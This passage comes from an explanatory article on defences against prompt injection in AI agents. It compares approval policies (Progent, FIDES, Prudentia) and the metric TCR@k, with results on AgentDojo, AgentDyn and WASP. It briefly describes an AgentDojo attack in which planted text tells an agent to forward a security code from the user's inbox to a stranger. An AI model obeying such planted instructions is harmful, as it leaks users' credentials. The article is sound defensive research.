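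AgentDyn's results don't include the time users may spend answering an agent's requests for confirmation in real use. In the benchmark, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation at steps such as fetching a verification code, and so failed the task. Li and colleagues prevented this by adding an instruction to finish every task without asking.

In the monitor example, the first policy has no rule for email, so opening the inbox would be an expansion under the current version of Progent, and the default approver would ask the user about it. The user then has to judge whether buying a monitor requires access to email. This is hard because one of AgentDojo's attacks tells the agent to send a security code from the user's inbox to a stranger. For both the purchase and the attack, the agent first needs to read an email that contains a code. They differ in where the code goes next, which a rule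 for reading email doesn't show.

Some approvals are risky even without an attacker. In AgentDyn's GitHub suite, an upload can conflict with changes already on the server. The tool then returns an instruction to either download those changes first or force the upload and overwrite them. A user who approves a forced upload without understanding it could erase a colleague's work.

Kolluri and colleagues also warn of confirmation fatigue, in which users see so many security prompts that they start approving them without much thought. The studies they cite date from 2011 and 2016, before agents of this kind existed, but it is easy to see why users would stop checking. If one request in a thousand is malicious, someone who approves everything is right 999 times and may never notice the exception. Narisetty and colleagues want tests of these defences to report how often each one asks for approval.

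Only 6% of Progent's updates on AgentDojo need approval, but that figure doesn't measure how well people judge the requests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, and Shi and colleagues assumed much the same for manual review. Neither group tested how ordinary users respond, so how much protection a real approver adds is still largely a guess.

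### Counting how often an agent has to ask

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual tests overstate how much defences hinder agents. These tests let the undefended agent send emails and make payments freely, but count a defended agent's task as failed if a policy blocks a call. In practice, many agents already ask before they act. In the editor Visual Studio Code, for example, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat runs read-only tools without asking but needs the user's approval for other calls. A defence that can show that some of those calls are safe spares the user from approving them.

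To measure this, they propose two numbers. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals across all the tasks an agent completes. The task completion rate at *k*, or TCR@*k*, limits the approvals for each task:

TCR@*k* = tasks completed with at most *k* approvals each ÷ all tasks

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes alone, and TCR@∞ is the share it finishes when the user will approve any number of calls. Earlier studies in effect compared the TCR@0 of defended agents with the TCR@∞ of undefended ones.

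They tested four agents on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and averaged five runs. The agents completed similar shares of the tasks when approvals were unlimited:

| Agent | When it asks | Approvals in total | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| ordinary, with data labels | when a call breaks the policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
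| FIDES | when a call breaks the policy | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | when a call breaks the policy, or to have data endorsed | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the agent which policies apply and how the data is labelled, so the agent can plan a route that needs fewer approvals. The reduction was larger with o4-mini, where total approvals fell from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2 with Prudentia, or from about one for every two completed tasks to one for every four. However, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% instead of 75.7%).

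On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the ordinary agent averaged between 1.0 and 3.7 per task. WASP's user tasks consist only of posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never has to act on what a stranger wrote. AgentDyn's tasks do require this, so an agent like Prudentia would have to ask for approval much more often.

The total number of approvals can mislead without the completion rate. It covers only completed tasks, so an agent that finishes nothing scores a perfect zero, as CaMeL would on AgentDyn. It also leaves out the interruptions in failed runs. Kolluri and colleagues observed that in most of those runs the agent kept attempting actions that broke the policy, each of which would have prompted another question to a real user. TCR@*k* is the better guide because unfinished tasks lower it.

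Fewer approvals can also mean fewer chances to catch the agent's own errors. A policy check can show that planted text didn't cause a booking, but not that the agent chose the right date. Kolluri and colleagues therefore say such checks can replace human approval only where the approval is meant for security.

They didn't test Progent, but their count can be compared with its manual review setting, in which a person checks every task's first policy. The 74 AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed with Progent would require at least 74 reviews in that setting. The ordinary agent in the table asked for approval 48.2 times, even though it asked before every consequential call. The models differ, but the ordinary agent's count is probably lower mainly because many AgentDojo tasks only read data, which it doesn't ask about. Progent could reduce the number of reviews by not requiring them for first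 policies that permit only harmless reads.
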